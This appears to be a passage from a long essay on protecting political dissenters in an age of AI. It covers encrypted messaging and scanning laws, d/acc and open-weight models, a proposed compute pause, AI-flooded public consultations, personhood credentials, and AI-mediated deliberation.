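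One person can't keep a conversation private alone, since everyone in it has a copy. Suppose each member of a group of 20 has an independent 5% chance of using an assistant that leaks. The chance that no assistant leaks is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the group has about a 64% chance of exposure even though each member's risk is small.

Governments can also scan messages on the device itself. Client-side scanning software checks pictures or text before encryption or after decryption and reports what it finds, so messages would no longer be private even though the encryption still works. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest from the anoni.net community, cites a 2021 paper in which security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

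### European and British law

The European Union has argued since 2022 over "Chat Control", critics' name for a proposed law against child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's original proposal included scanning encrypted messages. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, negotiators had provisionally agreed by June 2026 to exclude end-to-end encrypted content, although they could still reverse this.

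An interim regulation adopted by the EU in July lets companies voluntarily scan messages until 3 April 2028, but it expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. Member states and the European Parliament disagree about what should replace it. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known abuse images, new ones and adults grooming children. The Parliament wants searches to cover only known images and specific suspects, with approval in advance. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that this approval would have to come from a judge.

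Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still open on 2 December. For now, European law exempts encrypted messages from scanning and lets companies scan the rest.

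Britain has targeted backups instead. Phones often copy their contents to the manufacturer's servers, so messages that were encrypted in transit can end up stored in a form the manufacturer can read. Apple's Advanced Data Protection prevents this by keeping the keys to backups and other stored data on users' devices, where Apple can't reach them. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the government secretly ordered Apple to stay able to read its users' stored data.

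In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain, though Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) describes the change as a restriction on new users. Ministers had refused to confirm that the order existed, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases, confirmed it on 19 November 2026. The tribunal found that the government had not shown that confirmation would harm national security. It has not ruled on whether the order was lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

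### The case for lawful access

Democratic governments have serious reasons for wanting to read some messages, since terrorists and child abusers use encryption just as dissenters do. Martin quotes a British government spokesperson who argued that a judge can already authorize a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that the online world should be no different. The spokesperson added that decisions about how to protect the public should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Child-protection groups make a similar case in Europe. The Internet Watch Foundation maintains that software can match known abuse images effectively while preserving privacy.

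The comparison with a house search leaves out scale. Police need officers and hours for every house, which limits how many they can search, and the occupant usually finds out. Once a company has built a way to read one customer's backup, it can read a million more with little extra work. The company also can't ensure that only honest officials will use this access. In 2024, hackers whom US officials linked to China broke into American telephone companies and reached the systems those companies used for court-ordered wiretaps.

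In *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, Privacy International calls the British powers disproportionate and says it has challenged them in court with Liberty, another civil-liberties organization, and others. Secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge who is right. Officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that the details of any access scheme would probably become public anyway. They also doubted that criminals would switch to another service.

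For a moral minority, today's safeguards on access to private messages matter less than who will control that access later. A future government can replace the judges or widen the definition of extremism, then use the access already in place. Some security experts would rather let police hack individual suspects' devices with a warrant, which, like a house search, requires effort for each target. This compromise works only while hacking takes a lot of effort, and AI is making it easier.

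### Bans, seized phones and informers

On the enforcement test, encryption raises D, the direct cost of repression, and p, the chance of retaliation. The fully automated ruler in the earlier example gained 8 by silencing dissenters and lost only 5, with a D of 1 and an expected loss of 4 from retaliation. If p stayed the same, encryption would have to raise D above 4 to protect the dissenters. If private organizing also raised p from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected loss from retaliation would rise to 6, and D would only have to exceed 2.

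A ruler can often get around encryption without breaking it, by regulating or punishing the people and companies that use it. Russia blocked Signal in 2024, and the following year it made sellers install Max, a state-backed messaging app, on new phones. Chinese law requires internet companies to help the authorities decrypt messages. In serious cases, India can order large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message, without requiring them to reveal its content.

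Police can also seize a dissenter's phone. British law already lets the authorities order a person to unlock encrypted data and imprison anyone who refuses. Messages that delete themselves limit what the police will find, but they don't stop an officer from threatening a prisoner's family. Encryption doesn't keep out informers either. The British government of the 1790s put spies inside radical societies, and a spy in an encrypted group receives every message. AI could make infiltration cheaper by posing convincingly as a member of hundreds of groups at once.

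Even so, encrypted messaging protects many people by forcing a ruler to seize phones and recruit informers. Each arrest takes effort and people may notice it, while software that reads every message can find a new group before it has ten members. The abolitionists survived their worst decade because they kept in touch, and encrypted messaging could help a modern movement do the same. It would be less help in returning to public campaigning, because members would again have to reveal who they were or trust a pseudonym.

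Private communication also depends on power staying divided, though less obviously than exit does. Apple could keep offering protected backups elsewhere after withdrawing them in Britain, because Britain doesn't govern other countries. American officials objected to the British order partly because a foreign government had made it. Tor protects its users only while no single body can watch or run most of the relays. Anyone can copy encryption software, but few dissenters can make their own chips or phones. Whoever controlled the factories and operating systems could record what people typed without having to break the encryption.

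## Does defensive and decentralized technology protect dissenters?

Encryption protects people because scrambling a message takes far less computation than unscrambling it without the key. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants engineers to build many more technologies that favour the defender in this way, a programme he calls d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others.

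Buterin introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), shortly after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto praising technology and markets. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but worries about what AI could do to freedom. Even the worst emperors had limited attention and had to rely on local agents, so their opponents could regroup somewhere far away. He fears that with AI to gather and interpret information, a board of five people could control a whole country.

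### Defence without a central protector

Buterin judges technologies by how much they favour defence over offence and how much they depend on a central authority.

| | Works without a central authority | Relies on a central authority |
|---|---|---|
| Favours defence | Air filters, encrypted messaging, vaccines that any clinic can make | Compulsory surveillance to catch attackers early |
| Favours offence | Artificial plagues that a small group could release | An army of robots under one command |

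In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin argues that pursuing only defence or only decentralization is dangerous. If people spread technology widely but neglect defence, catastrophe remains a constant risk, and someone may offer protection from it and then rule permanently. If they build defences under central control, the people in control may become the danger. His example is a proposed "freedom tag", a wearable device that would continuously upload video and audio of its wearer for machines to check.

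Buterin thinks liberal politics depends on people being able to defend themselves easily, because they then don't need a strong ruler to protect them. Where defence is hard, they may fight until the strongest wins. *My techno-optimism* argues that mountains helped Switzerland survive while it left many decisions to its cantons and to referendums. It makes a similar claim about Zomia, a highland region of Asia whose peoples long lived outside any state.

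Good defences can also remove a government's excuse for coercion. Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Air filters already slow its spread, and pocket testers warn people when it is nearby. About 60% of people voluntarily wear masks when warned and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months. This would help dissenters because a government that faces fewer emergencies has fewer pretexts for repression, such as those Britain's government had in the 1790s.

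The geographical examples are weak evidence, since Afghanistan is also mountainous and its terrain has not reliably protected dissenters. James C. Scott, the political scientist whose history of Zomia Buterin cites, thought that roads, telephones and aircraft had largely ended the region's independence after the Second World War. New defensive tools would therefore have to restore the protection that remote terrain provided before those technologies arrived.

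Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, makes a related argument in *The Technology of Liberalism*. He distinguishes technologies that give people more power to reshape the world from those that protect each person's sphere of freedom, and he fears that AI will advance the first kind much faster. His examples of protective technology include encryption, home batteries, 3D printers and AI that users control privately even on rented computers. Laine has a commercial stake in the subject because his company, Workshop Labs, is trying to build a more decentralized AI economy.

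Laine also sees a tension in the programme. People who trade depend on one another, so they are less likely to coerce each other. A community that makes everything for itself is harder to starve, but outsiders have less reason to leave it in peace.

### What a small group can do with its own AI

Once a group has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't withdraw it, read what the group types or change how it answers. Dissenters could use one to translate pamphlets, search thousands of pages of public records, draft legal complaints or look for weaknesses in their own software. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes communities that already value this independence. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone.

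The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both gaps were slightly smaller when the companies released the weights.

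| Open-weight model | Days behind when released |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The French company Mistral also publishes the weights of large models, so dissenters can choose among developers under three governments. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

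Open models can trail closed ones by only a few months and still be much less capable. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months, using tasks ranked by how long they take a person. The length of task that the best closed models can handle has been doubling about every 5.5 months. At that rate, they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)), or about twelve hours rather than seven. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a government working closely with a leading developer could be further ahead than public comparisons suggest.

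Running the best open models also takes powerful hardware. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would fill 550 gigabytes of memory even if each were stored in only four bits. A union or a congregation might buy a server that large, but a lone dissenter would probably have to use a smaller and weaker model. If the dissenter rented a bigger machine instead, its owner could cut them off.

A group can own a copy of an AI model without knowing what its makers put into it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the official definition of open source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium, however, released the weights, data and training code of its national model. Dissenters who need to know what shaped an AI's answers might reasonably prefer a model like this to a stronger one that discloses less.

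### Electricity, parts and supplies

A group's own AI is of little use if the authorities can turn off the electricity. A computer that draws 500 watts continuously uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day. In a sunny place, a 400-watt solar panel might supply 1.8 kilowatt-hours a day, so seven panels and a battery could keep the computer running. A cloudy winter would require more panels or shorter hours.

A 3D printer lets a small group make simple parts, such as a bracket for a solar panel or a case for a radio. Buterin thinks tools that let people live without long supply chains are among the most underrated defences, partly because they are hard to use for attack. He also praises Starlink, a satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the war. But one company runs the satellites and can decide where the service works.

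Tools that a community runs locally still come from distant factories. A village can generate its own electricity, but it can't make solar cells or computer chips, and China makes most of the world's solar panels. Many panels last 25 years or more, so a village could withstand a long embargo on them. An embargo on computers would be harder to withstand, because few last nearly as long.

### Who could train the next model?

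A downloaded model stays as it is unless someone improves it. A small group can use a few powerful chips to adapt one to its own language or texts, but training a large model from scratch normally takes thousands of chips in one place. The chips exchange results after every training step, which requires very fast connections.

Engineers have found ways to spread training over many sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps. The sites then combine their changes and start the next round from the combined model. Because they exchange results once every 500 steps instead of after every step, ordinary internet connections may be enough. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method on machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters, while Ergo has 110 times as many.

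Better methods can't make up for a shortage of chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is among China's largest AI data centres, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

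A model that Colossus 2 could train in 100 days would take Horinger almost four years. It would take volunteers with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s about 310 years, even if their slow connections caused no delay. The volunteers would also fall further behind while they worked. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, and that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

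Governments can also restrict the supply of chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and, because of American export controls, doubt it will catch up by 2030. A government that can hold back one of the world's largest technology companies could easily keep chips from a group of dissenters.

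Dissenters therefore depend on large companies to keep releasing open models. The US government debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. If every major developer stopped releasing weights, existing copies would still work but would soon be outdated. If the present trend continued for two years, closed models could handle tasks about 36 times as long as the best open ones could.

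Buterin himself doubts that many competing AIs would stay in balance. He stresses that Ethereum's developers had to work deliberately to stop any one program from running most of its network. The largest program's share fell from above 70% to under 45%. He expects advanced AI to be harder to balance because the leading system could improve itself and widen its lead.

### Objections from Buterin's critics

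Some critics reply that technology can't protect people whom a ruler is willing to hurt, since police can threaten a dissenter until she gives up her password and can easily spot solar panels on a roof. But threatening people doesn't defeat every defence. A clean-air system has no password to give up, and arresting one owner of a downloaded model doesn't delete the other copies. A group can also split a key among five members in different countries so that any three must cooperate to use it, which means police who caught one member couldn't unlock anything.

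The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks the programme may leave most people dependent on those who make the tools. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), he writes that he could in principle rewrite his open-source browser but in practice has to use it as it comes. AI that writes software has weakened this objection, since people who can't program can now ask for many of the changes they want. Nielsen anticipated this but argued that specifying what one wants is also a rare skill.

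Defensive technology can also protect abuse. A sect could use encryption to hide how it treats its children, and a well-defended town could ignore courts that tried to help such children. Switzerland is an uncomfortable example for Buterin because local self-government there protected the majority's moral view against dissenters. Swiss men refused women the vote in national elections until 1971, and one canton kept women out of its own elections until the country's highest court overruled it in 1990.

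This is a reason to favour tools that protect individuals from their own communities as well as from the state, such as a private phone for a girl who wants to leave a sect. Defences shared by a whole town, such as a wall, mainly help whoever runs the town.

A more fundamental objection is that rulers respect people who can hurt them. Laine cites research by MacInnes and colleagues that links political power to weapons. Scarce bronze weapons favoured small elites, and cheaper iron ones made larger armies useful. Armoured knights then concentrated power again until firearms made mass armies important. On this account, ordinary people gained influence because rulers needed them to fight and had to fear them.

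The history supports the critics more than it supports Buterin, but it doesn't give them a workable policy. Autonomous weapons favour whoever can buy the most machines, so rifles would no longer make citizens dangerous to a well-equipped government. Giving everyone weapons powerful enough to frighten such a government would also arm the few people who want to destroy everything. Dissenters need people who can punish a ruler by other means, such as courts, rival politicians and foreign states.

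Open models create a related danger because anyone can use them to attack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that nobody can recall a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards. In the institute's hacking tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a similar gap between open and closed models. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that an open-weight model could break into a widely used web browser for about $1,000 of computing.

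AISI also acknowledges that open models have benefits, including private use and some kinds of safety research. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and the gap gives them several months' warning of what attackers will be able to do. That may be long enough to repair a browser, but it is much too short to improve the ventilation of every school and hospital. The case for open release is therefore weaker for models that could help someone make a plague.

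Nielsen raises a harder version of this problem, in which a ruinous technology might be so easy to make that no defence would work, and people would be safe only until somebody discovered it. d/acc offers no solution to that possibility. He also argues that markets provide too little safety. COVID-19 vaccine makers kept almost none of the value they created, which suggests that companies will invest too little in defence unless the incentives change.

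### Buterin's pause button

Building these defences could take decades, and AI may advance too quickly for that. Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism of his first essay. He would prefer to respond by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years.

Under his plan, every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that shut the chip down unless it received a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not stop one owner's machines while letting another's run. Consumer devices would be exempt.

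The all-or-nothing rule would protect dissenters because nobody could use the pause to disable only their computers. A pause could also narrow the gap in computing power between dissenters and the state. If a government had 100,000 times as much computing power as a network of dissenters using home computers, a 99% cut to the government's computing power would reduce that advantage to 1,000 times.

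However, Buterin's decentralized programme would then rely on a central authority. Any one of the three bodies could stop almost all the world's advanced AI by withholding its signature, or demand concessions in return for signing. If each body had a 2% chance per year of failing to sign for a bad reason, such as political capture, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 6% a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that chance to about 0.1%, but would also make a justified pause less likely. If each body had a 50% chance of recognizing a real danger and refusing to sign, the three-signature rule would trigger a pause 87.5% of the time, and the two-signature rule only 50%.

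The pause would also take time to prepare, because existing chips don't have the lock. Huawei alone had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. If every new chip had the lock from today, the world's total computing power doubled every nine months and all the old chips stayed in use, chips without the lock would still supply more than a tenth of the total for about 30 months. A 90% cut would be impossible until then, and a 99% cut would be impossible for about five years.

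Governments would have to let inspectors into their data centres, including military ones, to check that nobody was using chips without the lock. Rival states might agree to this if each feared the other's AI. A single dominant state would have no such reason. It could build unlocked chips for itself and use the lock to control everyone else. Buterin describes the pause as a stopgap because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in five years.

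### What would keep working under a hostile state?

On the enforcement test, d/acc mainly raises D, the ruler's direct loss from repression. The fully automated ruler in the earlier example gains 8 by silencing dissenters and expects to lose 4 through retaliation. If defensive tools raised D from 1 to 5, the ruler would lose 9 in total and leave the dissenters alone. But the ruler's technology improves too, and if AI then cut D by a factor of ten, to 0.5, the ruler would lose only 4.5 and would attack.

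A self-sufficient community trades less with the rest of the country, so it has less cooperation to withdraw from the ruler. Automation would remove this disadvantage once the ruler no longer needed anyone's cooperation. The community would have to acquire its equipment before then, while the ruler still allowed people to buy it.

| Tool | What a hostile state could do | What would probably remain |
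|---|---|---|
| Air filters and locally made vaccines | Restrict supplies, though this would endanger its own supporters | Most of the protection |
| Downloaded AI models | Ban them and search for large computers | Hidden copies, increasingly outdated |
| Solar panels and batteries | Confiscate them or ban sales | Years of electricity for those who keep them |
| 3D printers | Restrict printers and materials | Simple parts until materials run out |
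| Training across many sites | Trace the traffic and seize the machines | Sites in other countries |
| Hardware pause | Refuse inspections and build chips without the lock | Little, unless other states can enforce it |

Tools already in many homes would last longest, especially if they needed no connection to anyone else. They could help a minority keep its records and educate its children through a bad decade. They would help much less against a state that controlled the world's chip factories and could wait for the dissenters' computers to break.

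## Can petition and protest still carry weight?

Hidden networks and home-made electricity can keep a minority going, but to end a practice it objects to, it has to reach the people who defend that practice. It can use petitions and protests to show rulers roughly how many people object and why. It can also use them to put pressure on rulers, by hinting that the objectors might, for example, vote against them, strike or fill the streets. The 519 petitions that reached Parliament in 1792 did both. A law can protect the flow of information by making officials accept petitions and allow marches. It can do much less about pressure, which depends on whether rulers have anything to fear from the objectors.

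### The gag rule

The First Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees the right to petition the government. In the 1830s opponents of slavery used that right on an unprecedented scale, sending Congress 130,000 petitions in one year. Many asked Congress to abolish slavery in the District of Columbia, which it governed directly.

In May 1836 the House of Representatives adopted a resolution by Henry Laurens Pinckney of South Carolina to "table" every petition about slavery, or set it aside without action. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, the House stopped reading these petitions aloud, printing them or sending them to a committee. They were tabled automatically, without any member having to propose it. Northern Democrats backed Pinckney. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gag Rule in Congress*, they thought the petitions were inflammatory,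 dangerous to the Union and took up too much of lawmakers' time.

The House renewed the rule every session until 1840, when it became a standing rule, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Under the 1840 version, the House refused to accept antislavery petitions at all. The First Amendment had not changed, and citizens could still write, sign and post whatever they liked, but the majority had stopped considering antislavery petitions and no court required it to.

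John Quincy Adams, a former president who by then represented Massachusetts in the House, moved to strike out the gag rule at the start of each session, and the House repealed it in 1844. DocsTeach credits the repeal to his argument that stifling petitions was unconstitutional whatever one thought of slavery. But Adams had made that argument for years, and the House acted only after northern Democrats stopped supporting the rule. The rule had also given abolitionists a second cause, since northerners who cared little about slavery cared about their own right to be heard, and politicians who ignored them risked losing their votes.

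### Too many letters to read

The northern Democrats' complaint about time had some basis, and today's officials have more reason to make it because of AI. A letter to a ministry used to carry weight partly because somebody had spent an evening writing it, but an AI system can write a thousand different letters in minutes.

Suppose 50 nurses write to a health ministry about a practice that troubles them, and 450 other people write about other things. If officials have time to read 500 letters, they will read all 50 from the nurses. If a campaign adds 20,000 machine-written letters and the officials read a random 500, they will see about one from a nurse.

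Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 12 countries for surges in submissions to government services. They found 84 that officials or reputable outsiders had attributed to AI, including surges in responses to public consultations in Germany, Britain and Japan. In 87% of the cases, people were using AI to produce sophisticated text with little effort and doing the rest by hand. Most seemed to be acting in good faith. The researchers don't claim to have measured how much of the increase AI caused, and some of the rises began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

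A few campaigns appear to have sent comments in people's names without their knowledge. In June 2025 the air-quality authority for greater Los Angeles rejected, by 7 votes to 5, a plan to charge fees on new gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments against the plan, when most items attract a handful. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The authority's staff contacted a small sample of the people named as senders. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages.

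Five replies are too few to show how many comments were false, and nobody has established how the campaign used AI. The board had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. According to Canary Media, environmental and health groups have asked officials to investigate.

An earlier, larger but much cruder flood of responses hit a 2023 British government consultation on restricting disposable vapes, among other measures. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the health department classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. About 80% of the remaining respondents supported the restrictions. If all of them answered that question, counting the bots would have cut apparent support to about 19%.

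Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that bots responding to the consultation ticked boxes but wrote nothing. The department ignored their responses, and the vape ban went ahead. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) notes that fake comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission followed a standard text with synonyms swapped. Newer campaigns may be harder to catch because a language model can give each invented citizen a different argument and life story.

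Officials have begun to defend themselves. In the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, German and Japanese authorities dismissed consultation responses in batches, and the Japanese authorities also blocked some network addresses. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. These barriers are quick to set up and usually work, but they deter poor people and those who struggle with technology more than they deter a well-funded campaign.

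Screening out bots also gives officials a respectable way to ignore people. The researchers who studied the vape consultation had to accept the department's list of bots because they couldn't check it. Nothing suggests that the department cheated, but it alone decided which responses to discard, and nearly all of those opposed its policy. A less honest department could discard genuine responses from a moral minority, whose members often use similar phrases because they have read the same pamphlets.

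### Proving that a signer is a person

A personhood credential would let officials count people without learning who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a system that relies on two things AI can't do, which are to turn up in person and to forge strong cryptography. Their second assumption looks less secure since the discoveries of December 2026, so any new system would need post-quantum methods. For someone signing a petition, it could work like this:

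1. She shows an issuer evidence that she is a real person, such as a passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given her a credential.
2. The issuer signs a credential for her phone to store. The phone adds a secret number that the issuer never sees.
3. When she signs the petition, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the website that she holds a valid credential and tells it nothing else.
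4. Her phone also combines the secret number with the petition's name to produce a code. If she signs again she will produce the same code, so the website can reject the duplicate. Another petition gives a different code, so nobody can tell that the same person signed both.
5. The credential expires after a while, and she has to show again that it is hers. This makes stolen or rented credentials less useful.

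Many kinds of organization could issue credentials. A state could offer one to everyone with a tax number. Private bodies could rely on biometrics or on existing members vouching for new ones. The company World scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. The petition's organizers then have to allow for people who hold more than one. With five issuers, 100,000 signatures could come from as few as 20,000 people. Most people wouldn't bother to sign five times, but a determined campaign might encourage them to.

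European Union law already requires each member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes that a person show this state identity once to a registered issuer and receive a limited number of anonymous tokens to spend on websites. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognize them when someone spends them.

A state that supplied the identities and controlled the issuer might still learn who had collected tokens, though not where they had used them. Porcelli acknowledges that the user's network address is visible without Tor, and that current wallets can't enforce the limit on each person. The tokens also don't show who wrote a comment, so a person can still submit a machine's argument, which is reasonable if she agrees with it.

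### How an issuer could shut dissenters out

Anonymous credentials protect people who have them, but a hostile issuer could refuse to enrol members of a banned sect, decline to renew their credentials, or require a document they can't obtain. Adler and colleagues mention that a government could keep special enrolment hardware out of the country or seize control of it. About 850 million people have no official identification, so some people would be excluded even without malice. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026) points out that the providers of state identity services can restrict or deny access at their discretion.

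Exclusion would do more damage once credentials were common. Today an official who receives an anonymous letter has to judge it by its contents. If most letters came with a credential, the official could assume that the rest came from machines, including those written by the sect's real members.

Having several issuers helps only if the petition website accepts their credentials. A church could issue credentials to its members, but the government might not recognize them. Using a small issuer can also reveal which group a signer belongs to, since anyone who signed with the church's credential would probably be a member. The best arrangement for dissenters would be a few large issuers in different countries, with a law requiring officials to accept credentials from all of them. Keeping a slower route open, such as signing on paper in front of a witness, would also help people who have no credential.

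### How many signatures earn an answer?

Governments can ignore petitions, so some countries require officials to respond once enough people have signed. In Britain, the government replies to petitions on Parliament's website that get 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers debating those that get 100,000.

Britain has about 55 million adults. Suppose that 5% of the people who hold a view will sign a petition for it.

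| Share of adults who hold the view | Number of people | Signatures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55,000 | 2,750 | Nothing |
| 1% | 550,000 | 27,500 | A written reply |
| 4% | 2.2 million | 110,000 | Parliament considers a debate |

A minority of 1% would get a letter but no debate, because 18% of its members would have to sign to reach the 100,000 signatures a debate requires. In a country with a tenth of Britain's population and the same thresholds, it wouldn't get the letter either. The first British petition against the slave trade had 300 signers, so it would have received neither a letter nor a debate.

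AI could make this worse even for a minority that never used it. If automated campaigns helped popular petitions collect ten times as many signatures, Parliament might raise both thresholds tenfold. The minority's 27,500 signatures would then meet neither. Personhood credentials would help by letting officials keep the thresholds low. A parliament could also reserve some hearings for petitions that fell short and choose among them by lot, so that nobody could screen out the unwelcome ones.

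An answer to a petition may still be worthless. About 1.4 million Europeans signed an official citizens' initiative to end the caging of farm animals. The European Commission responded in 2021 by promising to propose a law by the end of 2023, but it missed the deadline, and nobody could penalize it for that.

Switzerland gives signatures more force. Any 100,000 voters, about 1.8% of the electorate, can require a binding national vote on changing the constitution. A minority of 1% would fall short even if every member signed, but with help from sympathizers it could get its question onto the ballot, where it would need a majority. Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming by 63% to 37% in 2022, but the campaign had made the whole country consider the question.

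### The Habermas Machine

Some researchers hope to use AI to help people with different views understand one another, and not only to count how many hold each view. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments.

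Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election and showed the group the leading drafts. Members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce new statements for a final ranking.

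In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the system's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained volunteers rather than professionals, so this was a modest test.

Groups also agreed more afterwards. The margin between agreement and disagreement grew by about eight percentage points on average, and the share of unanimous groups in one set rose from 23% to 39%. Margins didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. In a separate trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

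To see how the system treated minorities, the researchers placed each opinion and each group statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement, then estimated how much weight the minority's side had in the statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was 0.29, matching their share. After members wrote criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, so criticism increased the minority's influence, at least on the wording.

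People's opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. This doesn't show that the machine changed anyone's mind, and the researchers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group had seen and how far its members moved. But a minority can still shrink during a process that treats its words generously.

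These minorities were also large, since one person in a group of five is 20% of it. If 1% of the population held a view, about 95% of randomly chosen groups of five would have no one who held it.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that including many more people by simply enlarging the group might produce bland statements. They suggest instead seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters' statements.

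This makes each step easier to check, but it could dilute a rare view. If 1% of the 1,000 residents held a view, those ten people would probably sit at nine or ten different tables, each outnumbered nine to one. If the system weighted everyone in proportion, their view would have a weight of 10% at those tables and 1% in the final statement. The machine's statements in the 2024 experiment averaged 126 words, and 1% of that is about one word.

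AI summaries of public opinion may underrepresent people in the minority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked language models to summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented people who considered themselves a minority less well than it represented everyone else.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be organized around reaching it. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. The system could produce such a statement, but it searches for whatever people will endorse, and a frank account of a moral disagreement may score badly.

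*Habermolt* (2026) identifies a different limit, that people still have to read, write and come back, and proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate on their behalf. Twenty dissenters could then be represented in every discussion in the country. But everyone might feel free to ignore them, as happened to the Korean juniors when an AI passed on their views.

### Does looking for agreement bury rare views?

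Taiwan's government has used Polis, an online tool, in consultations. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes how the software groups people with similar voting records and looks for statements that are popular in every group. One of its scores for a statement multiplies together the estimated approval in each group.

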